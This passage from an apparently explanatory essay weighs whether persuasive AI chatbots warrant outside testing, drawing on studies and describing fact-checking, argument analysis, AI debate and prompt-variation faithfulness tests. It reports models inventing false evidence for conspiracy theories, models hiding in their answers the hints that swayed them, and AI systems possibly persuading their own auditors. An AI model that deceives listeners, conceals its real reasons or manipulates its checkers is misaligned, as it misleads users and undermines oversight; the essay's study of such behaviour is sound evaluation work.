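These illustrative figures don't show that skill alone makes a speaker uninformative. A speaker who convinced 60 per cent of listeners when right and 30 per cent when wrong would be twice as persuasive as the weaker speaker and just as informative. Skill guarantees weak evidence only when a speaker can persuade nearly everyone. A speaker who talks 90 per cent of listeners into falsehoods can't have a ratio above 100 ÷ 90, or 1.11, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to 53 per cent at most. Current systems are some way from that level. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI won over 48 per cent of the people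 who had opposed a policy, and even if it did as well with false conclusions, its ratio could in principle be slightly above 2. So premise 1 depends on the difference between a system's success with truths and its success with falsehoods, which most persuasion experiments don't measure.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasive power in a quiz. Participants answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. Most chatted as they answered with a persuader, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers secretly told the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, and they paid the human persuaders for success. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6 per cent of the time when it was right and 45.7 per cent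 when it was wrong. The figures for human persuaders were 85.1 and 35.4 per cent.

Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders when arguing for both right and wrong answers, but a quiz taker's agreement with a human was slightly better evidence that the answer was correct. If persuaders argue for right and wrong answers equally often, an answer on which Claude and the quiz taker agree has a 66 per cent chance of being correct, compared with 71 per cent for a human persuader. This is the pattern premise 1 predicts, although the difference is small. The percentages also include people who would have given the same answer without help, so they partly reflect what the quiz takers already knew.

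The prior odds also matter. If the resident knew that a system argued for true conclusions nine times out of ten, she would start with odds of 9 to 1, and even a ratio of 1.09 would make her 91 per cent confident. Almost all of that confidence would come from the system's record rather than from finding it convincing. She can't learn that record from a single conversation, but an outside tester could tell her.

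### Does AI argue as well for falsehoods as for truths?

Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories come close to answering this question directly. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the participants' theories false and only 2 per cent true, yet the standard version of GPT-4o raised belief in them about as much as it lowered it. A version without safeguards also raised belief by 13.6 points and lowered it by 12.1.

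In a later experiment, 1,272 people talked to one of four newer models. The researchers left each model's own safeguards in place but gave it permission to invent evidence. These are the results when they told the models to argue for a conspiracy theory:

| Model | Change in belief (points) | Tried to argue for the theory | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
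| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

With the opposite instruction, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Gemini was more persuasive when it argued for the truth, but Claude and Grok were not.

When told to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5 per cent of conversations and refused to take part in another 15.6 per cent. Suppose 100 operators tell a model to argue for a truth, 100 tell it to argue for a falsehood, and it always obeys the honest ones. At these rates GPT-5.2 would argue for the truth about 162 times and for a falsehood 21 times, so 88 per cent of its arguments would have a true conclusion. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figure would be about 51 per cent. A listener would therefore have much better reason to believe GPT-5.2, but she couldn't tell this from her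 own chat. This advantage may not extend far beyond conspiracy theories, because it depends on the model recognising that a claim is false. A model can do that when told to argue that the moon landing was a hoax, but it can't know how free buses will affect next year's traffic.

GPT-4o also failed to argue for the theory more often when the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments. This happened in 15 per cent of conversations, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

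Large changes of mind are another exception to the symmetry. The model without safeguards was about 2.3 times as likely to move people by at least 40 points when it argued against a theory as when it argued in favour. If a listener's new view would otherwise be as likely to be right as wrong, that ratio raises the chance that it is right to 70 per cent. A listener who changes her mind a lot may therefore have better grounds for her new view than one who shifts a little. However, participants began at about 55 on a 100-point scale, so they had less room to rise by 40 points than to fall by 40, which may explain some of the difference.

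A model's leanings might also affect how well it argues. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports that models debating subjective questions were more persuasive when they defended the side they already preferred. If this is also true with human listeners, a model's success in persuading them would be some evidence of which side it favours. That evidence would be useful only to someone who knows whether the model tends to favour true claims.

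### Can the listener rely on the argument itself?

The odds calculation considers only the fact that the resident is convinced, but she can also assess the argument itself, and a good argument is good whoever makes it. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) accepts this but points out that readers have limited time and expertise, so they need some evidence about the source to decide what to read, how far to trust the details and when to stop and check. This applies to human authors too, so it is a reason to want information about any source, and a reason to distrust AI only if that information is unfavorable.

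Stafford is more optimistic in *Language models are persuasive*. He points to the finding that models are most persuasive when they supply facts and evidence, which he thinks is good. That would fully answer premise 2 if the facts were always accurate and fairly chosen. But listeners rarely notice inaccurate facts, and accurate ones can also mislead. In the quarter of Costello and colleagues' conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy theories still rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two experiments, and by 5.1 points in the one where the model was told to be accurate.

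Misleading people with true statements is known as paltering. A chatbot could say, correctly, that governments have carried out secret experiments on their own citizens, and leave the reader to conclude that the trails behind aeroplanes are another example. Checking each claim separately would not protect her, whether she did it or someone else did. Premise 2 therefore looks sound, but paltering also makes the tester's job harder.

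Fluency is also a poor guide to how well an AI system can judge arguments. In people, skill at arguing usually comes with some ability to tell good arguments from bad ones. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) found that models could hold coherent debates and sway both opponents and audiences, but couldn't show that they understood argument quality or whether a claim had supporting premises. It also found that people who suspected they were dealing with an AI were more critical of its arguments.

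*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* extends the worry to argument in general. It assumes that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes without becoming reliably truthful, and concludes that beliefs people form through argument would then suffer from "undercutting defeat", which means they would lose their support without being shown to be false. If a thermometer reads 20 degrees and its owner learns that it has been stuck there for a week, the room may well be at 20 degrees, but the reading no longer gives her a reason to think so. Similarly, a persuader's success in convincing people gives them no reason to believe a claim if it would be equally likely to convince them whether the claim was true or false (a likelihood ratio of 1).

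This conclusion requires extreme persuasiveness, or at least a ratio very close to 1, and GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests that developers can prevent such a ratio. The conclusion is also a problem for supporters of testing, because if arguments in general lost their force, so would the argument in an auditor's report. Testing could restore people's grounds for belief only if they could recognise a reliable tester by something other than its arguments, such as its record.

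### When one system makes the same mistake a million times

Premises 1 and 2 could both be true of one persuasive person in private life, but the problem becomes a public one when the speaker has many listeners. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* suggests that the main risk may be the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content, more than the persuasiveness of single messages.

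Even if a chatbot is no more persuasive than a human canvasser, it can mislead more people and be cheaper to test per conversation, because it has many more conversations. If a chatbot makes the same false claim in 2 per cent of its conversations about transport, it misleads 20,000 people over a million conversations. A canvasser with the same error rate and 10,000 conversations in his career misleads 200. A test that costs £100,000 adds 10p to each of the chatbot's conversations and £10 to each of the canvasser's.

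A developer can correct a repeated mistake everywhere at once, but somebody has to find it first. If rival systems misled two people in opposite directions, both would still be wrong, even if their errors cancelled out in the average of an opinion poll. A better objection to outside checks is that ordinary use may change few minds, as Kalla's eight-week experiment suggests. The less a system influences people, the less harm testing can prevent, while the test costs the same.

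In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) has a different concern about scale. He compares AI advice to "nudges", small changes in how someone presents a choice, such as enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. One employer's pension form matters little, but he fears that if AI systems frame choices for everyone, people will stop learning from their own attempts and lose control over their own judgments. He proposes that AI instead ask questions, as Socrates did, and leave users to reach their own conclusions. There would then be fewer AI conclusions for anyone to test. But questions also steer people, as they would if a chatbot asked the resident only about families who can't afford the fare.

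### The builders' interests and the "marketplace of arguments"

Developers can test their own systems, and many do, so the case for outsiders depends on premise 4. Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that chatbots will earn their money from advertising, as search engines have, and that companies will sell control over the chatbots' biases to the highest bidder. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes a subtler warning from Hackenburg and colleagues that even if both sides of a dispute can use the best systems, suppliers can bias the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for. GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, is a welcome use of that power, but a company can also use it to stop its model from arguing for an ordinary policy such as free buses.

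McKenna thinks this kind of power is the best reason to worry about persuasive AI. Nobody can think of every argument on a subject alone, so people depend on what he calls the "marketplace of arguments", in which friends, newspapers, think tanks and universities supply reasons that others use. Ideally, it contains a representative selection of arguments, including the central ones on every side. People need time and effort to add to it, but an AI system can produce huge numbers of arguments in minutes. Only a few companies have the resources to build the leading systems, so a small group could decide which arguments most people meet. Even well-meaning companies could distort the selection by favouring conclusions they sincerely believe.

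One objection is that building a persuasive system is easier than McKenna supposes, since the *Science* study made a model that runs on a laptop about as persuasive as GPT-4o. This weakens his point about manufacture more than his point about the market, because most people will keep using a few popular chatbots. AI could also widen the selection of arguments people see. As he observes, a chatbot will argue for or against almost anything on request, so the resident could ask for the case against free buses if she thought to, even though nobody in her town may have written it.

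Companies also have a commercial interest in being accurate, because customers may leave a chatbot that misleads them. But this works only if customers find out. In Costello and colleagues' experiment with the model without safeguards, people's trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the model argued for a conspiracy theory, compared with 0.37 after it argued against one. The difference is small, but if anything, a company competing for users' trust would have gained more from the misleading version.

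### Can a rational argument wrong the listener?

The argument so far concerns mistakes, but some philosophers think a persuader can wrong a listener even when every reason is true and the conclusion is correct. If they are right, developers have a duty that doesn't depend on how often their systems make mistakes.

In *Asking before Arguing?*, Stevens and Casey note that people don't directly control their beliefs. Unlike a patient, who can walk away from an operation, someone who has understood an argument can't decide that it will have no effect on her. One changed belief can alter many others, and with them her plans and relationships. They call this the "autonomy worry". They still reject a general rule of asking permission before arguing, because it would absurdly require everyone to stay silent. Asking reveals that the speaker has an argument, and that alone may influence the listener,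 so the speaker would need permission to ask. The same would apply to telling stories and voicing opinions. Stevens and Casey do think that particular cases may still require consent.

They also think open argument has a safeguard, because it draws the listener's attention to what is affecting her beliefs. A resident who asks about bus fares knows that she will get reasons, but she has no such warning if a chatbot slips a case for lower taxes into a chat about her household budget.

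Breakey argues that a speaker who hides a relevant fact to lead a listener to the correct view violates an implied agreement, since she would want to decide on all the evidence she considers relevant. The speaker also fails to respect her ability to reason and to run her own life. A method passes Breakey's "sunlight test" if it would still work if the listener understood it and had agreed to it. Hiding the fact fails this test because the speaker gains by appearing to be a frank and fully informed adviser. Good intentions don't excuse the speaker. By this standard, a health chatbot that hid a vaccine's rare side effects to encourage vaccination could wrong its users even if they were better off vaccinated.

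In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, McKenna separates the question of whether a listener changed her mind rationally from the question of whether it was permissible for the persuader to change it. A film of a factory farm may give viewers good reasons to object to what they see, even if it states no argument. A method that would bring about a rational change of mind may still be impermissible.

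If concealment is what makes rational manipulation wrong, disclosure may be enough to fix it. A chatbot that says it presents only the bus company's side leaves the resident free to look for the other side. Someone needs to check that this notice is true, but nobody needs to test whether the chatbot's reasons are good. This view therefore supports narrower scrutiny than the four premises do. It also hardly applies to a chatbot that leaves out the passenger survey without anyone intending it, although the resident would be just as misinformed.

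### Nobody tests human persuaders

Barristers, priests and newspaper columnists persuade people for a living, and nobody measures their persuasive power before letting them speak. Most have interests of their own. Their audiences can't check every fact, and a popular broadcaster can repeat one mistake to millions. A human who convinced 48 per cent of listeners when right and 44 per cent when wrong would be as uninformative as an AI with the same figures. So all four premises are true of some people, and free societies have good reasons not to test them. Anyone who wants to test AI has to find a relevant difference between AI and these people, or accept that the same argument would justify testing them too.

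Human persuaders often have roles that everyone understands. Jurors, for example, expect a barrister to argue one side, and the opposing barrister argues the other. This distinguishes human persuaders from a general-purpose chatbot that seems neutral, but not from a campaign chatbot that is labelled as one.

McKenna considers whether human persuaders differ from AI ones because they have "skin in the game". Human persuaders must at least look committed to what they say, while an AI will argue for either side, like the sophists of ancient Greece, who taught argument for money. He is cautious about this idea, since people often lie because they have something at stake. Barristers also argue for whoever hires them, and few people object.

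A stronger reason to check AI systems but not human commentators is that a tester can put the same question to a model 10,000 times under different instructions. Testing a columnist's future arguments would mean interrogating someone who has a right to speak and to keep her thoughts to herself, and it would reveal little about what she will write next year. Testing a model doesn't intrude on anyone in that way. A chatbot's mistakes are also harder for opponents to hear and answer than a broadcaster's, because they are scattered across private conversations rather than made in public.

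Some human persuaders already face scrutiny. Many countries license financial advisers and limit what drug companies may claim in advertisements. These rules apply where listeners depend heavily on the speaker and could lose a lot, however eloquent the speaker is. So beating a champion debater isn't a sufficient reason to test an AI. The better reasons are that a popular chatbot talks privately with enormous numbers of people and that testing it costs little per person reached. On those grounds, a duty to accept testing falls mainly on widely used systems. A local campaign's chatbot that holds a few hundred conversations is much more like a canvasser.

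### From a duty to a condition of deployment

A person could accept all this and still object to requiring tests before deployment. The requirement is justified only if those tests predict what happens after release and an untested system would do more harm than delaying its release.

A model's persuasive effects are hard to predict before release because operators write their instructions afterwards. An instruction to be accurate more than halved GPT-4o's power to promote conspiracy theories, so outsiders who certified the model would learn little about a bus company's chatbot built on it. The comparison with medicines is also limited, because few drug injuries are as easy to undo as the false beliefs in Costello and colleagues' experiments, which a correction more than reversed. Ordinary users may never receive a correction, though. Delaying a release would also delay its benefits, since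 the same systems can talk people out of false beliefs.

Any condition would probably refer to something like truth or balance, which creates a political difficulty as well. McKenna argues that people who disagree about a subject will also disagree about whether a system meets the condition. His example is a public health campaign that uses AI to promote a new vaccine. Someone who thinks the vaccine's risks outweigh its benefits will not accept that the chatbot is persuading people of the truth, whatever the result of the official test. Governments could avoid part of this dispute by testing how a model responds to instructions to deceive, because people can see differences between models on such a test without taking a side on vaccines or bus fares. Among the four models allowed to invent evidence for conspiracy theories, the share of false claims ranged from 4 to 89 per cent.

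## How can the reasons given in a conversation be tested?

The value of a rule that requires testing depends on how good the tests are. Researchers have four main ways to test the reasons given in a single conversation: checking the facts, questioning the argument, having a second AI argue against it, and changing the prompt to see whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

The message about free buses can go through all four. Suppose its three facts are correct: the neighbouring city ended fares two years ago, journeys there have risen by 30 per cent, and fares cover a tenth of the cost of running the resident's buses. But the message leaves out the neighbouring city's survey, in which most of the new passengers said they used to walk, so these true facts would lead the resident to expect fewer cars.

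### Checking the facts

An automated fact-checker needs only the text of the conversation and access to the web. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), an entry in a fact-checking competition, describes the usual steps. The fact-checker picks out the claims worth checking, looks for existing fact-checks, gathers evidence, compares each claim with that evidence and writes a short explanation of its verdict.

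Studies of persuasion use a shorter test. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o list the checkable claims in every message. A version of the same model with web search then scored the accuracy of each claim. To test the scores, the researchers hired two professional fact-checkers to go through 198 messages by hand. The model's accuracy scores correlated with the fact-checkers' scores at 0.84, and its claim counts correlated with theirs at 0.87.

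This is good agreement, but the correlation would be just as high if the model scored every message 10 points too generously. Error rates also depend on the cutoff researchers choose. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50 out of 100. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues counted a claim as false only if it scored below 40. A claim that scored 45 would count as inaccurate under the first cutoff but not as false under the second.

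A checker can also be too suspicious. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared a small OpenAI model's ratings of how misleading claims were with the verdicts of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. The model correctly rated 92 per cent of the false or mostly false claims, but only 52 per cent of the true or mostly true ones. Ten conversations of 37 claims each, with one claim in ten false, would contain 37 false claims and 333 true ones. At these rates the model would flag about 34 of the false claims and 159 of the true ones. More than four-fifths of its warnings would then be false alarms, and few people would keep reading warnings that were usually wrong. Some of those warnings might be deserved, however, since a mostly true claim can still mislead, and the claims PolitiFact checks may be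 harder to judge than those in an ordinary chat.

Some claims about money are easier to check. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, describes a system called VeriFin that compares financial claims with filed data and tests the arithmetic with a logic program. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while competing systems accepted between 6 and 92. A similar tool could check against the city's accounts whether fares cover a tenth of running costs.

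Taking a claim out of its conversation can change a fact-checker's verdict on it. For example, no one can check "Journeys have risen by 30 per cent" without knowing where and since when. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes checking each extracted claim a second time with the missing context restored. If the two verdicts differ, the extraction left out important context.

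The bus message would do very well on a fact-check because its three facts are true. Its prediction about cars might not count, because the checking instructions in *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of social media posts, class predictions, opinions and jokes as having no checkable claim. The message could therefore get a perfect score without anyone examining the prediction, which its conclusion depends on.

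Some checkers have a label for accurate statements that mislead. *Fact-check?* uses "mixed" for them, although missing context doesn't change its main verdict on whether a claim is true. The system in *Task-Oriented Automatic Fact-Checking with Frame-Semantics* (2025) can call a claim "Half-True" if it omits important details. But its instructions limit it to the data it has retrieved. If a search for passenger numbers finds them but not the survey, the system has no basis for using that label.

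Splitting the message into separate claims makes this worse. *SoK* points out that a sound claim can mislead when readers infer more than it supports, and that even a split that keeps every claim true may lose what the text implied. Readers would conclude nothing about cars from "bus journeys have risen by 30 per cent" alone, and do so only because of the sentences that follow it.

A few researchers look for the missing facts directly. The system in *Latent Causal Void* (2026) compares an article with related coverage and writes out the fact the article lacks. It could find the passenger survey if a local newspaper had reported it. Deciding which omissions matter is harder, because honest writing also leaves things out. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) found that misinformation more often omitted comparisons and the views of people with a stake in the matter, while real news more often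 omitted complexity.

Counts of misleading statements are probably too low, because these statements are harder to identify than false ones. In experiments with AI persuaders, Jones and colleagues found false statements in 51 per cent of the AI's conversations and misleading ones in 37 per cent. They suggest that the difficulty of identifying misleading statements may partly explain the lower figure.

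### Questioning the argument

Argument analysis looks at how the claims fit together. It starts with a map of the argument, including anything the argument needs but doesn't say:

- **Claim:** The neighbouring city ended fares, and bus journeys there rose by 30 per cent.
- **Unstated assumption:** Many of the new passengers would otherwise have driven.
- **Intermediate conclusion:** Free buses would mean fewer cars.
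- **Claim:** Fares cover only a tenth of running costs.
- **Conclusion:** The city should stop charging fares.

The map shows that the case for fewer cars rests on an assumption for which the message gives no evidence. Software can draw such maps, though not perfectly. Stieger, Terberger and colleagues (2026) report in *TruthSplit* that a small model running on the user's own computer extracted the parts of an argument with 75 to 80 per cent accuracy, and a large commercial model with about 95 per cent. People who tried the tool rated its extraction of claims 6.7 out of 10 on average.

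The next step is to ask what must be true for the argument to work. The philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues catalogued common patterns of argument, which they called argumentation schemes, such as arguments from analogy, from expert opinion and from consequences. Each scheme has standard objections, called critical questions. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes these questions as a way of judging an argument by exposing the assumptions behind its premises. For the bus message, a checker would ask whether free buses are likely to reduce traffic, what evidence supports this, and whether the neighbouring city is similar enough to be a guide.

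Language models can also write critical questions. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) describes earlier research which found that the models' questions and Walton's tend to address different aspects of an argument, so a checker has reason to use both. Some of the models' questions were too general, introduced ideas that weren't in the text, contained bad reasoning, or tested only reading comprehension.

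Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, turned this approach into a test of AI systems. They gave nine language models 200 moral dilemmas that have no clearly right answer. The test has four steps:

1. The model gives its verdict on a dilemma. The researchers record the reasoning it writes beforehand and the justification it gives afterwards.
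2. A judge, which is also a language model, identifies the scheme in each text and rewrites that scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma.
3. The model answers the questions.
4. Two judge models score the answers.

The judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored each answer on whether its claims were reasonable to believe, were relevant, and gave enough support to the conclusion. They also scored the defence as a whole. A defence failed if it received the lowest mark on any of these points.

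| Model | Average score (0–1) | Defences that failed | Same scheme before and after the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | Not available |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 77.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 79.5% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 12.8% | 66.5% |
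| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 58.0% |

The judges agreed in 89.6 per cent of cases on whether a defence had failed, and a person settled the other 352. Because most defences passed, the judges would have agreed fairly often by chance. If each had marked 18 per cent of defences as failures at random, which is about the overall failure rate, they would have agreed 70 per cent of the time (0.18² + 0.82² ≈ 0.70). They disagreed on about 30 per cent of the defences by Claude and Llama, the two models with the most failures. Some of Llama's problems were technical, because it often ignored the required answer format.

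Claude's average score matched DeepSeek's, but Claude failed about 13 times as often. Hedging is the likelier explanation. Across all the models, low-scoring answers were about as long as high-scoring ones, but used words like "might" and "perhaps" more often and expressed more self-doubt. Only 2.1 per cent of defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument. Favouritism doesn't explain Claude's failures, since Claude was judging its own answers and GPT-5.4 failed them about as often.

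A model that becomes less certain under questioning may be doing what an honest adviser should. If someone asks whether the new bus passengers used to drive, "perhaps not" is a better answer than a confident yes. Henselmans and colleagues accept that their scoring can't distinguish a justified concession from an evasion. This is a particular problem when testing persuasive systems, because a chatbot that never concedes a point could score higher than one that admits its evidence is weak.

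Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so the study could measure whether the judges agreed but not whether they were right. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) used mathematics problems and shows that a checking model can help to correct an answer without knowing the right one. The checker assessed only whether each step supported the conclusion. Llama 3.3 70B solved 96.2 per cent of the problems by itself. This fell to 90.2 per cent when the researchers added a confident wrong hint, and rose to 96.6 per cent after the checker criticised its reasoning.

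Criticism can also make answers worse. On questions about cause and effect, the models in Chang and Geng's study changed from a right answer to a wrong one under pressure 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 2.1 per cent in mathematics. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do this less often. Whether free buses reduce traffic is a question about cause and effect, so if a chatbot drops its claim about them when criticised, a checker shouldn't treat that as proof that the claim was wrong.

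Argument analysis exposes the weak point in the bus message, because the obvious critical question is where the new passengers came from, but it doesn't answer that question. If the chatbot mentions the survey when asked, the checker discovers the omission. If it replies that many people must have left their cars at home, the checker knows only that the message gave no support for its main claim.

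### Setting a second AI against the first

One way to test the reasons is an AI debate, in which two systems argue for different answers and a judge, who may be a person or another model, decides between them. Each system has a motive to find evidence against the other's case. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) explains the hope that keeping up a consistent deception should be harder than exposing one. The judge can also concentrate on the points where the two sides disagree, and so has less to do than a fact-checker.

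Experiments in 2023 and 2024 found that debate helped judges identify the correct answer in reading comprehension, mathematics and coding. In a review of this research, Henselmans and colleagues point out that such experiments have to assign one debater a wrong answer. Debaters with a wrong answer tended to concede in one of the 2024 experiments and were less persuasive in a 2025 study. This makes the judge's job easier than it would be if those debaters were committed to their answer. Claude Opus 4.6, however, showed little reluctance when Costello and colleagues told it to argue for conspiracy theories.

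*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate on claims about COVID-19, on which people already had strong opinions. Human judges' accuracy rose by 6.9 per cent after they read a debate and fell by 1.3 per cent after they consulted a single AI adviser. The resident's situation is closer to consulting a single adviser, which makes this some of the best evidence that hearing an opponent helps. Debate raised accuracy by 15.2 per cent among people with mainstream beliefs about the disease, so everyone else must have gained much less. AI judges given human personas reached 78.5 per cent accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for people.

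A more recent experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), found a larger gain for people. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate (p = 0.028), and less confident judges benefited more. The study also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the p-value for that rise is 1.0, so it is not evidence of a real effect. For weaker AI judges, the effect of debate ranged from a significant improvement to a decline.

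The two studies have conflicting results on AI judges, possibly because a judge has to be capable enough to follow the argument. If so, debate is least dependable when a cheap, simple model supervises a more capable one, which is how people would most like to use it.

In a debate about free buses, the opposing system would look for evidence that free buses don't reduce traffic, and the survey is the best evidence available. Once the opponent raises it, the chatbot has to address the finding that most of the new passengers used to walk. Debate is the only one of the four methods that gives one side an incentive to find the missing fact. It fails if the opponent doesn't find the survey either, which is more likely if both sides run on the same model and search the same sources.

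The opponent might also invent a survey, which would look much the same to the judge as a real one. The *Science* study found that models that argue more persuasively are often less accurate. The judge would therefore need a fact-checker for the disputed points. A debate raises objections that a fact-checker wouldn't have thought of, and the fact-checker can then find out whether they are true.

A skilled debater may also dodge the objection. Henselmans and colleagues cite a 2020 report on human debate experiments in which dishonest debaters avoided being pinned down and steered away from the weak parts of their argument. The bus company's chatbot could respond to the survey by talking about families who can't afford the fare. That may be a good reason for free buses, but it has nothing to do with traffic.

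### Changing the prompt

A debate can reveal the survey without showing why the chatbot left it out. Researchers use tests of faithfulness to look for the cause. They ask a model a question, change one feature of the prompt and ask again. If the answer changes, that feature influenced it. They then check whether the model's explanation mentions that influence.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. He gave them 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hints. Some hints, for example, favored the user's opinion, while others were hidden in data attached to the question or seemed to come from improperly obtained information. When a hint changed a model's answer, he searched for keywords to see whether the model had acknowledged the hint.

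The models acknowledged the hint in their preliminary reasoning in about 87.5 per cent of these cases, but in the answer in only about 28.6 per cent. Young thinks they recognise the influence and systematically suppress it. A more innocent possible explanation is that answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, somebody who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint. A keyword search is a crude measure, since a model might mention a hint to reject it, or describe it in words that the search doesn't cover.

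Outsiders can often read only a model's answer. Henselmans and colleagues couldn't score GPT-5.4's preliminary reasoning because OpenAI encrypts it. For Claude and Gemini, they had only summaries written by the companies' own systems, and other research has found that such summaries can misrepresent the reasoning. They also found that in 20 to 42 per cent of the dilemmas, depending on the model, the model justified its verdict with a different type of argument from the one it had used to reach it. Arguments from consequences were about twice as common in the justifications (16 per cent) as in the reasoning (8 per cent). A single judge model classified all the arguments, so some of these differences may be due to its mistakes.

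To test the bus chatbot, a checker could ask the resident's question 100 times with the company's instruction to favour free fares and 100 times without it. These results are invented:

| | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends free buses | 95 | 40 |
| Mentions the passenger survey | 4 | 70 |
| Mentions the instruction | 0 | Not applicable |

The instruction raises the number of recommendations from 40 to 95. If it never turns a recommendation into a refusal, it causes about 55 of the 95, or 58 per cent. None of the 95 answers mentions the instruction's influence. The test can't show whether the resident's own answer is one of the 55, since the chatbot might have recommended free buses to her without the instruction.

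The row about the survey is more useful to her, because it shows that the omission depends on the instruction. The checker can find this without knowing that the survey exists, by looking for facts that disappear when the instruction is present. *JANUS* (2026) studies the same behaviour under controlled conditions. The researchers review every statement of the evidence they supply for each scenario, then examine how a model with a goal distorts it. A writer can also mislead with true facts by changing their order, their emphasis or the precision of the numbers.

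Comparing prompts won't reveal the omission if the model has no information about the survey, because both sets of answers will leave it out. The checker also has to guess which feature of the prompt to change. An operator's instruction is an obvious candidate, but removing it would not remove a preference that the model acquired in training. An outsider can run the comparison only with access to the operator's instructions, or with enough access to the model to imitate them.

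An unfaithful explanation can still be a good argument, so the resident needs the other methods to find out whether free buses are a good idea.

### Disagreements about values and evidence

Even with the survey in front of them, residents could reasonably disagree. One may want free buses because poorer families would save money, while another would rather spend the money on buses for night-shift workers. A fact-checker would find no error to correct in either position. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* used subjective questions, so there were no right answers against which to measure the judges' accuracy.

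Software can at least separate this kind of disagreement from mistakes. TruthSplit first tests whether an argument's premises support its conclusion. It then assesses the conclusion from six political outlooks, including libertarian, religious-conservative and communist ones, and shows where they disagree. For example, a libertarian might object to paying for other people's bus journeys through taxes, even if this reduced traffic.

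Describing the six outlooks is a political task too. Stieger and colleagues asked three philosophy students to rate how important various factors were to each outlook on a scale from 1 to 10. Their ratings differed by at least 5 points in 39 per cent of cases. Everyone who evaluated the tool described themselves as a political centrist, so no self-described libertarian or communist judged whether the tool had represented them fairly. The evaluation also did not test whether the tool's reasoning was correct.

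The evidence may also conflict. One study might find that traffic fell by 2 per cent after the neighbouring city ended fares, and another might find no change. A checker that has to give each claim a single score could settle on 50 out of 100, the same score it might give a claim nobody knew anything about. *CoVer* (2026) treats conflicting evidence as a separate problem and also describes the weaknesses of relying on people to check claims. Professional fact-checkers can't keep up with the volume, and part of the public doesn't trust their choice of what to check. Notes written and rated by ordinary users can be as accurate as experts' verdicts, but they arrive too late to stop a false claim's early spread, and organised groups can manipulate the ratings.

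### When the checker is also an AI

All four methods can use a language model as the checker, but it may make the same errors as the model it is checking. In the *Science* study, GPT-4o wrote many of the arguments, listed the claims in them and scored the accuracy of those claims using web search. The search and the professional fact-checkers gave some protection against shared errors. But if a widely copied article contains the wrong passenger figures, a model may learn the error from one copy and a checker may confirm it with another.

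Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes, so agreement between two models is weak evidence unless someone has compared both models' judgments with people's judgments on the same material.

The result also depends on how capable the checker is. In Chang and Geng's study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to respond sensibly to criticism when GPT-4o was the judge. When the more capable GPT-5.2 judged the same responses, it found that Claude had often given in to pressure. GPT-5.2 cost about 17 times as much to run, so someone with a small budget might have relied on GPT-4o's more favorable judgment.

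A persuasive system might also persuade its checker. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with aims of their own could influence the people who audit them. An AI judge that reads an entire argument reads the same persuasive writing as the resident, and weaker judges sometimes became less accurate after a debate. A fact-checker that receives one short claim at a time is harder to persuade because it never sees the rest of the case, but for the same reason it can't notice that the passenger survey is missing.

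## How can persuasion be audited across millions of conversations?

Some slants appear only when somebody compares thousands of answers. A checker may find that one answer about free buses has its facts right, argues soundly and mentions the passenger survey, but the chatbot may still favour free buses across its answers as a whole. Finding such slants and measuring whether they change anyone's mind both take different tools from a fact-check.

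### Slants that no single answer shows

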